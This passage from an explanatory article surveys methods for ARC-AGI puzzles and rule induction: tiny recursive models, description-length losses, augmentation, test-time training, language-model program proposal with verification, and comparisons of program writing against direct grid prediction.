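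4. Return to step 2 with the new y and z. After at most 16 rounds, turn y into the output grid.

*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) gives the two updates, in slightly different notation, as

z ← f(z, y + x)

y ← f(y, z)

where f is the network. Both lines use the same f, and because x appears only in the first, the network can tell which update it has to make. If each round has six updates of z, for example, the network runs seven times per round. Sixteen rounds then amount to 224 layers of computation, with weights for only two.

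During training, the loss compares y with the correct grid after every round, so the network learns to improve answers at every stage, including wrong ones. Calculating the gradient through all the rounds would take a lot of memory, and both models avoid it. As *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) explains, HRM computes the gradient only from the final state of each of its networks and treats everything earlier as constant. TRM also includes the updates of z that led to the latest y, and it keeps a running average of its weights, which reduces overfitting.

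### How much the recursion contributes

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC competitions, tested HRM's components. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, on puzzles that the foundation keeps off the internet. Using HRM's hierarchy of two networks instead of a transformer of similar size made very little difference. The outer loop, in which the model repeatedly revises its answer, made a large difference, especially during training.

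TRM's higher score with a single network supports the same conclusion. However, Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed the number of layers, the gradient calculation and the averaging of weights, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of the hierarchy.

Even recursion may not be necessary. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the blogger mvakde describes an eight-layer transformer without recursion that scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as TRM. Training it from scratch took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. In mvakde's view, nobody has run enough ablations to show that HRM and TRM work because of recursion.

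This result shows that a network can reach TRM's level without recursion. Recursion may still help a model built around it, and ARC Prize's ablation suggests that it helps a good deal. Recursion and extra layers may be two ways of getting the same computation. Recursion would then save weights, but fewer than it appears. mvakde points out that TRM's count of 7 million weights leaves out more than 100 million others that store information about individual puzzles.

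The amount of training also complicates comparisons between architectures. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a revised TRM scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 44.6% and 7.8% for the original after the same number of passes through the data. Another model, URM, scored 53.8% and 16.0% with a single attempt per puzzle. Its ARC-AGI-2 score is nearly double the revised TRM's, but it has twice as many transformer blocks and trained for twice as many passes.

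HRM's original Sudoku score was also a poor guide to what its architecture could do. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) raised HRM's accuracy on very hard puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9% by adding several techniques, which put it ahead of TRM. Poggio Lab observes that HRM's intermediate answers break fewer and fewer of the puzzle's constraints, and concludes that the model is refining its answer rather than guessing and checking.

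### Compression as the objective

An alternative is to change the loss. The usual loss measures only how well a network predicts its examples, so a general rule and a memorised list can do equally well. A description-length loss also penalises the amount of information the network uses to reproduce the examples. AlexNot scores programs on the same principle.

Liao and Gu's CompressARC uses a description-length loss on ARC puzzles. Its network has only 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, the network starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone.

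The network is a decoder. It receives an array of numbers z, which acts as a short code for the puzzle, and produces all the puzzle's grids at once, including the missing test output. The main part of the loss is

bits needed to specify z + bits needed to correct the known grids

with a further penalty on the decoder's weights in the full derivation. For each number in z, training learns an average value and a spread. A number that varies as freely as the default, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, carries no information and costs nothing. Reducing its standard deviation to 0.1 costs about 2.6 bits.

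The better the decoder predicts the known cells, the fewer bits the corrections take. Writing out a 10-by-10 grid in ten colours takes 332 bits. If the decoder gives every correct colour a probability of 99%, the corrections take fewer than 2 bits.

The missing output adds nothing to the loss, whatever the decoder puts there. But storing each known output separately in z would add a lot to the loss, and using one rule for all the pairs usually adds less. A decoder that has learned such a rule will tend to apply it to the test input too. Chollet and colleagues stress that ordinary gradient descent does all of this without searching over candidate programs.

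CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, compared with 0.75% for Liao and Gu's ordinary image network. It solved 34% of the easier training puzzles, but only 4% on ARC-AGI-2. It took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

That comparison does not isolate the objective, because CompressARC also has a specialised architecture. For instance, recolouring or rotating a puzzle changes the network's output in the corresponding way. A result from mvakde also casts some doubt on the importance of compression, because the eight-layer transformer also scored 20% when trained on each puzzle separately with an ordinary loss. The transformer had other advantages, including augmented data, so compression may still matter for a network as small as CompressARC's. But CompressARC's score is weak evidence that the loss alone made the difference.

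The evidence from formal languages is stronger. In 2022, Nur Lan and colleagues trained recurrent networks to minimise the length of the network's description plus the length of the data's description given the network. The first length is the number of bits needed to write down the units, connections and weights, so it grows with each additional unit and each weight that needs many digits. Adding or removing a unit has no gradient, so the researchers used an evolutionary search.

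The resulting networks learned to add binary numbers. They also learned languages that require counting, such as the language of AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, the same pattern with C's added, and a language whose strings have as many C's as A's and B's combined. The networks were small enough for the researchers to read how they worked and prove that some were correct on inputs of any length. McCoy and Griffiths's distilled network, by contrast, made mistakes on long strings of A's and B's.

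The training objective affects whether a network learns chance patterns in its data. Suppose the true chance of switching from A to B is 30% at every point, but 36 of the 100 training strings that reach a fifth A happen to switch there. A network that predicts 36% at this point and 30% elsewhere saves about 1.2 bits over the whole dataset, compared with one that predicts 30% everywhere. An ordinary loss therefore favors the exception, while a description-length loss penalizes it if writing it into the network takes more than 1.2 bits, which it almost certainly would.

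In 2024, Lan, Chemla and Katzir tested this directly on one simple formal language. They showed that the theoretically correct network was not an optimum of the ordinary loss, even with the usual penalties on large weights, but was an optimum of a description-length objective. This isolates the effect of the objective much better than the ARC results do, because it compares the same correct network under different losses. However, the networks have only a handful of units, and an evolutionary search over weights becomes very slow for networks with millions.

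On ARC, the results of a compression objective also depend on the language in which the learner describes a puzzle. AlexNot scored about three times as high as CompressARC on ARC-AGI-2, but it used hand-written pattern-matchers.

### Symmetry and augmentation

Rotating or reflecting all of a puzzle's grids in the same way, or swapping colours consistently across them, produces another reasonable puzzle. Augmentation adds these new puzzles to the training data. There are 8 ways to rotate or reflect a square grid and 362,880 ways to rearrange nine colours while leaving the background alone, so one puzzle has about 2.9 million versions.

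A network trained on these copies learns that most rules do not depend on particular colours or directions. But the transformation can change the rule. For example, if every object moves down in the original, every object moves sideways after a quarter turn. If f is the original rule and g the transformation, the new rule is to undo g, apply f, and then reapply g.

Colour changes can also remove information that a solver needs. Suppose a rule fills enclosed areas with yellow, and yellow never appears in the inputs. After a random recolouring the fill might be green, and the solver could not tell this from the input. mvakde's training procedure therefore does not rearrange colours that appear only in outputs.

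Augmentation can also help at test time. The model solves several transformed versions of the test input, and the system reverses the transformation on each output and selects the most common grid. Mistakes that depend on a grid's orientation or colours tend to differ between versions, while correct answers are the same.

ARC Prize found that augmentation during HRM's training was critical, but that 300 versions of each puzzle were enough, where HRM's developers had used 1,000. It also found that augmentation at test time had a limited effect. For TRM, however, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that voting over 1,000 samples raised first-answer accuracy by 10.75 percentage points compared with a single pass. The effect on the official score may be smaller, because that score allows two attempts. Still, the 10.75-point gain is twice the gain from redesigning TRM.

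### Learned puzzle embeddings

When HRM and TRM solve a puzzle's test input, they receive only the test grid and an identifier for the puzzle, not its demonstrations. The identifier selects an embedding, which is a learned list of numbers. Training on the demonstration pairs adjusts this embedding along with the weights shared across puzzles. The shared weights can then hold operations that many puzzles need, while the embedding indicates which of them this puzzle uses and how.

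*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* tested this by replacing TRM's correct identifier with a blank or random one, and accuracy fell to zero. This shows that the trained network depends completely on its identifiers, but not that every network needs them, because TRM always had one during training. mvakde instead trained a new transformer without embeddings, along with other variations.

| Version of mvakde's transformer | ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation |
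|---|---|
| Full version | 44% |
| No puzzle embeddings | 24% |
| Positions numbered along a single line | 24% |
| Separate training for each puzzle | 20% |

Another ablation changed how the system encodes positions. The full version gives each cell three coordinates, so a cell and the one directly below it are neighbours. If the system instead numbers the cells of a 30-column grid row by row, these two cells are 30 positions apart, and the network has to learn the grid's width before it can recognise a vertical line. Encoding the grid's two dimensions raised the score by about 20 points. None of these changes involved recursion or compression.

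The embeddings are also why mvakde calls TRM's reported size misleading. A model that stores more than 100 million numbers about particular puzzles begins to resemble a lookup table, but it must still generalise to produce a correct test grid, because those numbers come only from the puzzles' demonstrations and not from the hidden test outputs.

### Training on the puzzle itself

A new puzzle has no embedding yet, so HRM and TRM cannot solve it without further training on its demonstrations. This is a form of test-time training. More conventional test-time training starts with a network that has already learned many other puzzles, then fine-tunes it for the new one.

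*LoopSight* (2026) describes a typical procedure for ARC-AGI-2, using a vision transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. The network first trains on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and synthetic examples. For each new puzzle, the researchers make augmented copies of the demonstrations and fine-tune all the weights on them. They do this twice, independently, and each resulting network predicts an output for ten augmented versions of the test input. The researchers then reverse the augmentations to get 20 complete grids and submit the two different grids that appear most often.

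*ARC-AGI and Small Models* cites a 2024 experiment by Akyürek and colleagues in which test-time training raised the number of solved puzzles from 5 to 29. The gain came from augmentation and fine-tuning together, since a few demonstrations without augmented copies would provide very little training data.

Researchers disagree about how much a network learns from other puzzles. ARC Prize found that transfer between puzzles had limited benefits for HRM, and that most of its performance came from fitting the evaluation puzzles. On that basis, HRM resembles CompressARC, which never trains on another puzzle. Yet mvakde's transformer scored 44% when trained on all the puzzles together and 20% on each separately.

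*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) compared TRM with VARC, a model that treats ARC as a vision problem, under equal training budgets. Without earlier training on other puzzles, test-time training worked very badly for TRM, while VARC remained competitive. How much a model benefits from earlier training therefore depends on its architecture. Two systems can also score differently because they had different amounts of prior training, rather than because of their design.

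ARC Prize applies the phrase "no pretraining" to TRM because the model learns nothing from text or other general data. But TRM does train on hundreds of ARC puzzles and on those of ConceptARC, a related collection. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) objects that such models absorb the benchmark's distribution into their weights. Among the systems discussed here, only CompressARC starts each puzzle without having trained on anything else.

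Another objection is that mvakde's transformer, like TRM, trains on the demonstrations of all the evaluation puzzles at once, whereas a person can solve one puzzle without seeing the others. mvakde accepts that the objection has some merit, and the separate-training result of 20% shows roughly how much joint training matters.

### From small networks to competition winners

NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, combined most of these techniques but was not trained from scratch. According to NVIDIA, its researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget built NVARC by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion weights. ARC Prize (2025) describes the complete system as an ensemble that included components from TRM and an improved version of the 2024 winner, a language model with test-time training. The team also generated large amounts of synthetic puzzle data. NVARC scored 24.03% on the private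 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle.

The runner-up, a team called the ARChitects, scored 16.53% with a model that revises its own output. The system scores each candidate answer by transforming the puzzle in several ways, computing the candidate's probability in each version, and multiplying the results. The team had described a version of this scoring as a "product of experts". Multiplying favours candidates that are reasonably probable in every version over those that are highly probable in most but improbable in the rest. For example, a candidate with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.125, while one with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 scores about 0.04.

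These results are good evidence for augmentation and test-time training, which all three top entries used in some form. They are weaker evidence that small networks can do without broad pretraining, because NVARC began with a language model about 570 times the size of TRM. Program search could still add to NVARC's techniques. When Case and Danger combined NVARC with AlexNot, the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which suggests that each system solved puzzles the other missed.

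By 2026, a network with about a fiftieth of the weights in NVARC's language model had passed NVARC's 2025 score. Faisal reports that this model, which has 76 million weights and was trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, more than four times TRM's score. The leaderboard uses the semi-private puzzles, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains, so the answers are not published. However, the three models' scores come from different sets of puzzles.

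The result is strong evidence that a network can make progress on ARC-AGI-2 without billions of weights or a large body of text. But a single score doesn't show how much architecture, synthetic data and training time each contributed, and Frieder's coding agents, which run on a language model with 176 billion weights, scored more than twice as high on the same leaderboard.

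## The case for neural proposals checked by running programs

Frieder's coding agents combine a neural network with program search. The network writes candidate programs, and the system runs them on the examples to see which work. Researchers who favour this design argue that each part makes up for a weakness in the other. Blind search spends nearly all its time on implausible programs, which a network trained on human code mostly avoids. A plausible program can still be wrong, but running it on known examples exposes most errors and takes very little computation.

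How well this works depends on the proposal distribution, which is the probability of the system generating each candidate program. A system that draws programs at random almost never finds a correct one. If a network gives the correct programs a combined probability of 1 in 20, the system needs 20 proposals on average. Such a network is very useful even though 95% of its proposals are wrong, provided that the check is reliable.

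### From predicting parts to writing whole programs

Two systems from 2017 introduced the idea in different forms. DeepCoder works on lists of integers, with a small language of operations such as Sort, Map and Filter. Its network predicts from the examples which operations the program contains, and an ordinary symbolic search uses the predictions to find the program sooner (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026, *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*). With 40 operations there are 2.56 million chains of four steps, but only 4,096 use just the eight operations that the network ranks as most likely, and the search can try those first.

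RobustFill handles text transformations like those in FlashFill, and its network writes the entire program, one symbol at a time. Both networks learned from randomly generated programs, which poorly represent the rules that people find interesting. This may be one reason RobustFill did poorly on Rule and colleagues' list functions.

*Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (Nye et al., 2020) extended the method from single functions to whole systems of rules. Its network reads a few examples and writes a set of rewrite rules, which the system then tests on those examples. For Lake and Baroni's invented language, one rule would be "x fep → x x x", where x can be any expression. The method outperformed neural meta-learning on an artificial language used to study human learning, on SCAN, and on translating number words from many languages into integers. A correct rewrite rule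 works for expressions of any length, whereas Lake and Baroni's meta-trained network failed on every SCAN command that required a longer action sequence than those in training.

A long program is harder to guess all at once, so some systems propose one step at a time. One network predicts an intermediate result, another writes a short program to produce it, and the system runs that program before moving on. Suppose the task is to turn [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. One solution subtracts 2 from every element, keeps the positive results and doubles them, so a good first target is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. The target [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] matches it in three of five positions but is useless, because no operation applied to each element separately can turn the two 1s into different numbers.

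Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, got better results when they trained the first network not only to imitate the steps of a reference solution but also to propose targets that made the second network's job easier. With imitation alone, the first network matched the reference steps more often, but the second network wrote correct programs less often. The improved system solved some tasks that the second network failed even when given the reference steps, and fewer than 2% of its solutions to those tasks matched the reference program. A proposal is therefore good if the rest of the system can use it, even if a person would have written a different one.

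### LLM-PV: five programs and a validation set

Large language models changed the source of the proposals. A model that has read a great deal of code already has a proposal distribution over programs, with no need for a special language or training on random programs. Singhal and colleagues tested how far this goes with a simple procedure called LLM-PV, for "propose and verify":

1. Split 200 labelled examples into 100 training examples and 100 validation examples.
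2. Put the training examples into a prompt that asks for a concise Python function, and rule out functions that are themselves trainable models.
3. Sample up to five programs in this way, independently of one another.
4. Discard duplicates and any program that fails to give an answer on some example.
5. Run the remaining programs on the validation examples and keep the one with the fewest errors.

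The language model is never given the validation examples or the results of step 5. This makes the search less efficient, since the model can't use one program's failure to improve the next, but it keeps the validation examples a fair test.

The procedure comes with a guarantee. Let p be the chance that a proposal is good, meaning that its error on new inputs is at most ε. The chance that k proposals are all bad is (1 − p)^k. For this to be at most δ/2, the number of proposals must satisfy

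k ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.689 / 0.0513 = 71.9, so 72 proposals are enough. With only five proposals, as in the experiments, p would have to be at least 0.52.

A good program also has to win the comparison in step 5, and a bad one might beat it by luck. Allowing for this with the other half of δ, Singhal and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen program's error is at most

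ε + 2√(log(4k/δ) / (2m))

where m is the number of validation examples. For 72 proposals and 100 validation examples, the second term is 0.42. That is a very weak promise for a yes-or-no task, where guessing gives an error of 0.5. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 1,730 validation examples.

The formula is so pessimistic because it also covers programs that make mistakes on the validation set. A perfect validation score justifies much more confidence. A program that is wrong on more than 4.6% of inputs has less than a 1% chance of passing all 100 random tests, so the chance that any of five such programs passes is below 5%.

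The harder problem is that nobody knows p in advance. It depends on the model, the task and even the examples in the prompt. The guarantee shows why a good proposer helps, but it can't be used to predict when a language model will be a good proposer.

### Results on thirteen tasks

Singhal and colleagues ran LLM-PV on 13 yes-or-no tasks with inputs of 100 symbols and tested the chosen programs on 10,000 new inputs. The table gives the accuracy for two models. "With tools" means the model could write and run code while working on a proposal.

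| Task | GPT-5-Thinking, with tools | GPT-5-Thinking, no tools | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity of the first half | 100% | 51.1% | 100% |
| Parity of 3 hidden bits | 100% | 50.1% | 100% |
| Parity of 10 hidden bits | 100% | 50.4% | 100% |
| Contains a fixed pattern (first pattern) | 100% | 78.4% | 100% |
| Contains a fixed pattern (second pattern) | 100% | 64.7% | 100% |
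| Is it a palindrome? | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Are two types of bracket balanced? | 100% | 79.9% | 80.7% |
| Parity after a local update | 100% | 50.2% | 52.9% |
| Is the number prime? | 100% | 52.9% | 100% |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 80.6% | 64.0% | 68.1% |
| Does a graph have many separate parts? | 96.9% | 51.0% | 96.1% |
| Parity of the SHA-256 digest | 50.1% | 50.2% | 50.3% |

GPT-5-Thinking with tools reached 100% accuracy on ten of the 13 tasks. Networks trained by gradient descent on the same 200 examples had barely beaten guessing on most of these tasks. The programs also worked on inputs of lengths absent from the examples. Given only ten-bit examples, LLM-PV found programs for pattern matching and for the parity of three hidden bits that were correct on 100-bit inputs.

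The exact wording of the prompt mattered little. Singhal and colleagues tried five wordings on each of five tasks. Accuracy was 100% with every wording on four of the tasks, and ranged from 77.9% to 86.7% on the fifth, the shifted primes.

SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Python's standard library includes it, so a program for this task is only a line or two long, and the bound for short programs implies that a modest number of examples would be enough to identify it. But the examples don't indicate which program to try, because every wrong program matches about half the labels. A proposer would have to guess SHA-256 without their help. Running the program would easily confirm a correct guess, so the hard part is proposing it.

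GPT-5-Thinking did far worse without tools. It solved only the parity of all bits perfectly, and open models of about 30 billion weights did no better overall. With tools, the model could test many ideas on the training examples before it submitted a program, so "five proposals" understates the search. Singhal and colleagues did not fix the number of ideas it could test for each proposal.

Tools alone were not enough, though. Singhal and colleagues also gave the same model and tools to AIDE-ML, an agent system that builds machine-learning models instead of writing a rule. AIDE-ML scored between 49.2% and 55.5% on every task.

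### How the model found the hidden bits

The result on ten hidden bits is surprising at first, because no plausible prior would lead a language model to guess the right ten positions within five attempts.

A reasoning trace in the appendix of Singhal and colleagues' paper shows that the model found the ten positions without guessing. It treated the examples as linear equations, as in Gaussian elimination, and solved them by computer. A system of 100 random equations in 100 unknowns has one, two or four solutions more than 99% of the time, and the correct one is easy to identify because it uses only ten positions.

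So a standard algorithm found the positions, and the language model contributed the idea of using it. The score of 50.4% without tools supports this reading. A programmer who suspected a parity rule could have run the same algorithm without a language model. The experiment is weak evidence that a pretrained model gives much probability to the correct program itself, but much better evidence that the model knows many algorithms and can pick one that suits the data.

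The language model contributed more in the trace for "parity after a local update". It first tried some simple rules and then a linear system, which failed because this rule is not linear. It then tested features that no ready-made solver had supplied, such as the bits at the ends of the string and the number of switches from 0 to 1, and found a combination that fitted every example. The rule does reduce to such features. Its definition updates every bit from its neighbours, but the label is 1 exactly when the last bit plus the number of switches from 0 to 1 is odd.

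The number of examples still mattered. With ten examples, LLM-PV scored about 50% on the hidden bits, as any learner must, because identifying the subset takes about 44 examples. With 100, it solved the hidden bits and primality but not the local update, which required 200.

### Five proposals or 500,000 programs

List functions provide a test closer to ordinary human learning. Rule and colleagues' program search, MPL, matched human performance on 100 of these functions, using up to 500,000 search steps per trial. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could account for the same human data with far fewer hypotheses.

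Their system writes each hypothesis both as an English sentence and as a Python program. The prior favours short sentences, and the likelihood depends on whether the program's output matches the examples. The system keeps a small set of hypotheses, known as particles, and updates them whenever a new example arrives:

1. Show the language model the current hypotheses and all the examples so far, and ask for revised hypotheses.
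2. Run the programs and give each hypothesis a weight according to its prior and its fit.
3. Drop hypotheses with low weights and duplicate those with high ones.

Suppose that after seeing [1, 3, 9, 7] become [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], the system has two hypotheses, "repeat odd numbers twice" and "repeat the first four elements twice". If [6, 9, 2, 8, 0, 5] then becomes [6, 6, 9, 9, 2, 2, 8, 8, 0, 0, 5, 5], running the two programs shows that both are wrong. The language model is given the failed hypotheses and the new example, and can drop the restriction from either hypothesis to get "repeat every element twice".

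With five proposals, this system predicted which of Rule and colleagues' 250 functions people find easy or hard far better than MPL did with 500,000. The 250 include 150 harder functions that Rule and colleagues had left out of their comparison. The system also best matched people's trial-by-trial learning curves on 70 of the 100 easier functions. MPL and a variant of the system that processed all the examples at once were each the best match on about half of the other 30. That variant fitted people's average accuracy less well, so the step-by-step revision seems to matter.

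A model of human learning should also fail where people fail, so a better fit to people doesn't necessarily mean better performance. In another experiment by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, based on a game in which players build shapes to discover a hidden rule, giving the system more computation eventually worsened its fit to people. The list-function result therefore doesn't show that five proposals solve more functions than 500,000 search steps.

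The two budgets also measure different things. A single proposal from a large language model takes far more arithmetic than one of MPL's edits, and the model was trained on a great deal of human text and code, perhaps including Rule and colleagues' published functions. But considering five hypotheses is a more believable account of how people search, since nobody has time to consider 500,000.

The same approach reproduces an order effect in human learning. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that rule when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. The system shows this effect because it revises a few existing hypotheses instead of starting over. An exhaustive search over all rules would give the same answer in either order.

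### Errors in a hypothesis search

Parab and colleagues investigated which part of such a system fails most often. They ran hypothesis search, a method Wang and colleagues developed for ARC puzzles in 2023, on the 100 easier list functions. A language model, the generator, writes 64 descriptions of the rule in English. Another call to a language model, the summariser, condenses these to eight. The implementor then writes eight Python programs for each summary and uses the error messages to revise failed programs for up to three rounds. A single task takes at most 64 + 1 + (8 × 8 × 3) = 257 calls.

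The system acquired functions at about the same rate as people and did clearly better than GPT-4o or Codex did when writing a program directly. Parab and colleagues counted a function as acquired on a trial if the learner solved it at least once on that trial. This criterion is looser than Rule and colleagues', which also requires all later answers to be correct.

At least one of the 64 descriptions was correct on 46.4% of trials, and at least one of the eight summaries on 34.5%. The implementor produced a program that fit every example on 61.2% of trials, so it often succeeded with a faulty description. The table shows how often the final program was right on the test input.

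| Correct description among the 64? | Correct summary among the eight? | Test input solved |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 95.9% |
| Yes | No | 75.3% |
| No | No | 37.0% |

Once the system had a correct description, writing and checking the program almost always worked, so the main bottleneck was thinking of the rule. Another language model judged whether each description was correct, so some of the apparent successes from wrong descriptions may be marking errors. Still, the differences between the rows are too large for such errors to explain them all.

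In 26% of the trials where the generator produced a correct description, the summariser dropped every correct one. It discards descriptions before they are run as programs, so the system can't apply a check that is reliable and takes little compute. Testing all 64 descriptions would avoid this, but would need up to eight times as many calls to the implementor.

Running a program on the examples also cannot rule out a wrong rule that happens to fit them all, as Li and colleagues found on ARC puzzles. LLM-PV reduces this risk by keeping 100 examples for validation, but an ARC puzzle has too few demonstrations for a solver to hold many back.

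### Training the proposer on its own search

If thinking of the rule is the bottleneck, a natural remedy is to improve the model that proposes rules. SOAR (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) does this by training a language model on its own searches. The model writes Python programs for ARC puzzles, the system runs them, and the model revises the ones that fail. Fine-tuning on these attempts improves the model's writing and revising of programs, and the cycle repeats.

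SOAR also trains on its failed attempts. A program that draws the wrong grids for one puzzle is a correct solution to a puzzle with those grids as its outputs, so SOAR can relabel the failure and get training data even from puzzles it has not solved. SOAR solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet and colleagues gave it second place among the papers in the 2025 competition.

DreamCoder also learns from its own solutions, but it stores what it learns as new functions in a library, while SOAR stores it in the weights of a network. In the guarantee for LLM-PV, both raise p. Neither can raise p for a kind of rule if it never proposes anything close to one, because it then has no useful attempts to learn from.

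### Searching a learned language by gradient

Language models propose programs in Python, which people designed. Macfarlane and colleagues built a system that invents its own language instead. Their Neural Language Interpreter (NLI) learns a vocabulary of tokens, each standing for an operation, from input-output pairs alone. It has two networks:

- The inductor reads the examples and writes a program, which is a sequence of tokens.
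- The interpreter runs the program one token at a time, applying the same network at every step to update the current output.

During training, the inductor receives all but one of a task's examples, and the loss measures how well the resulting program predicts the output of the held-out example. A small penalty on the number of different tokens encourages the system to reuse tokens.

A choice between separate tokens normally has no gradient. NLI therefore treats each token as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary and gradually sharpens the mixture towards a single entry, so gradient descent can adjust the whole program. Given a new task, NLI starts from the inductor's guess and several random variations on it, runs them on the examples, and adjusts them to reduce their errors while keeping the networks' weights fixed.

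Macfarlane and colleagues tested this on sequences of 20 symbols. The table gives accuracy on tasks outside the training distribution. All methods scored at least 95% on tasks like those in training.

| Method | Train on shifts of 1–5, test on 6–10 | Train on shifts of 7–9, test on 1–3 | Train on single operations, test on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Earlier system with a continuous program space, gradient search | 3% | 0% | 29% |
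| NLI, first guess | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| NLI, sampling more guesses | 10% | 0% | 23% |
| NLI, gradient search | 99% | 100% | 91% |

The inductor's own guesses were almost useless here, and sampling more of them hardly helped. Nearly all the success came from using the examples to correct the guess. An ordinary program search only tests whether a candidate passes, or perhaps measures how close it comes, but the gradient also indicates how to change the program.

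The learned language is partly readable. NLI used token 231 to shift a sequence by one place and token 476 to shift it by two. For a shift of eight places, which never occurred in training, the search found a program with four copies of token 231 and two of token 476. When Macfarlane and colleagues removed the step-by-step execution, or made either the programs or the intermediate results continuous, accuracy outside the training distribution fell from 97% to between 1% and 5%. This is good evidence that the gains come from the program-like structure and not simply from extra computation at test time.

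On DeepCoder's list-processing tasks, NLI was competitive with systems that had seen the correct programs during training. But its language is still very limited. It has no conditional branches, and its operations cannot take numbers as parameters, so "add 3" and "add 4" need separate tokens. The tests also don't include rules such as hidden parity, where a nearly correct program scores no better than a wrong one, so gradients would provide little guidance.

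### Coding agents on ARC-AGI-2

Many systems for ARC puzzles use a language model to write and test programs. According to the references in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, one that borrowed ideas from DreamCoder scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2, at an estimated $2.56 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Another system first evolved Python functions. Its developer later replaced the Python with English instructions and, using Grok-4, reached 79.6% and 29.4% on the same benchmarks.

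The switch to English poses a problem for the view that these systems work because they run code. These systems can still test English instructions on the demonstrations, but a language model has to carry them out and may make mistakes. However, some visual rules may be easier to describe in English than in Python. If so, the gain from better proposals can outweigh the loss from a less reliable check.

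Scores rose quickly in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen's system won that year's competition with 91.25%, and Faisal reports that four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's system ran offline on a hidden set of puzzles. Neither report explains how the system works, so its score is not evidence for program writing in particular.

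General-purpose models reached similar levels. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%, all in November 2026. These scores do not show whether the models tested explicit rules before answering.

Frieder's system is more informative because its design is public. Several agents work on a puzzle independently in separate workspaces, and a refiner inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs. The system reached its public score of 87.22 offline, on four small graphics cards in twelve hours, an average of about three minutes for each of the competition's 240 hidden puzzles.

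Much of the work went into fitting the language model onto the four cards. At 16 bits per weight, 176 billion weights would take 352 gigabytes, far more than the cards can hold. Frieder removed parts of the model, stored much of the rest at three bits per weight, and trained the compressed model to recover lost accuracy. One selected submission also used weights from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful work.

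This is strong evidence that a language model which writes and runs programs can solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on modest hardware, but weaker evidence about how much running the programs contributes. The refiner can change an output directly, so a final answer may not come from a program that passed every demonstration, and Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices in design, inference and training.

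## Whether to write the rule down or predict the answer directly

Frieder's score does not show how much writing the rule down helped. Most comparisons between program inference and direct prediction have a similar problem, because the competing systems also differ in size, training data and computing budget. A fair test needs two learners that differ only in whether they write the rule down or predict the answer directly. Li and colleagues came close to such a test on ARC-AGI-1, and Singhal and colleagues made a looser comparison using one language model on yes-or-no tasks.

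### One network trained to write programs, another to draw grids

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model on the same puzzles. Each training puzzle came with a Python program that solves it. One copy learned to write the program, and the other learned to write the test output grid.

To get enough puzzles, the researchers wrote Python solutions to 100 ARC training puzzles by hand. Each solution came with an English description and a second program that generates suitable input grids. Language models recombined these into new descriptions and programs, and running the programs produced the grids. The first experiments used 100,000 such puzzles. Later ones started from 160 handwritten solutions and used up to 400,000 puzzles.

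At test time, the program writer produces thousands of programs, and the system discards any that fail on the demonstrations. The grid predictor gives its most probable grids. The combined system uses a program that passes if there is one, and otherwise a predicted grid. The table shows the share of the 400 public evaluation puzzles that each method solved in two attempts. The last row comes from Li and colleagues' later version of the paper.

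| Training puzzles | Programs | Grids | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, written by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| 100,000, with descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| 200,000 | 30.5% | 19.3% | 37.5% |
| 400,000 | 38.0% | 29.1% | 47.9% |
| 400,000, with test-time training for grids | 38.0% | 39.3% | 54.4% |
| The same, with grids also ranked across augmented versions | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% |

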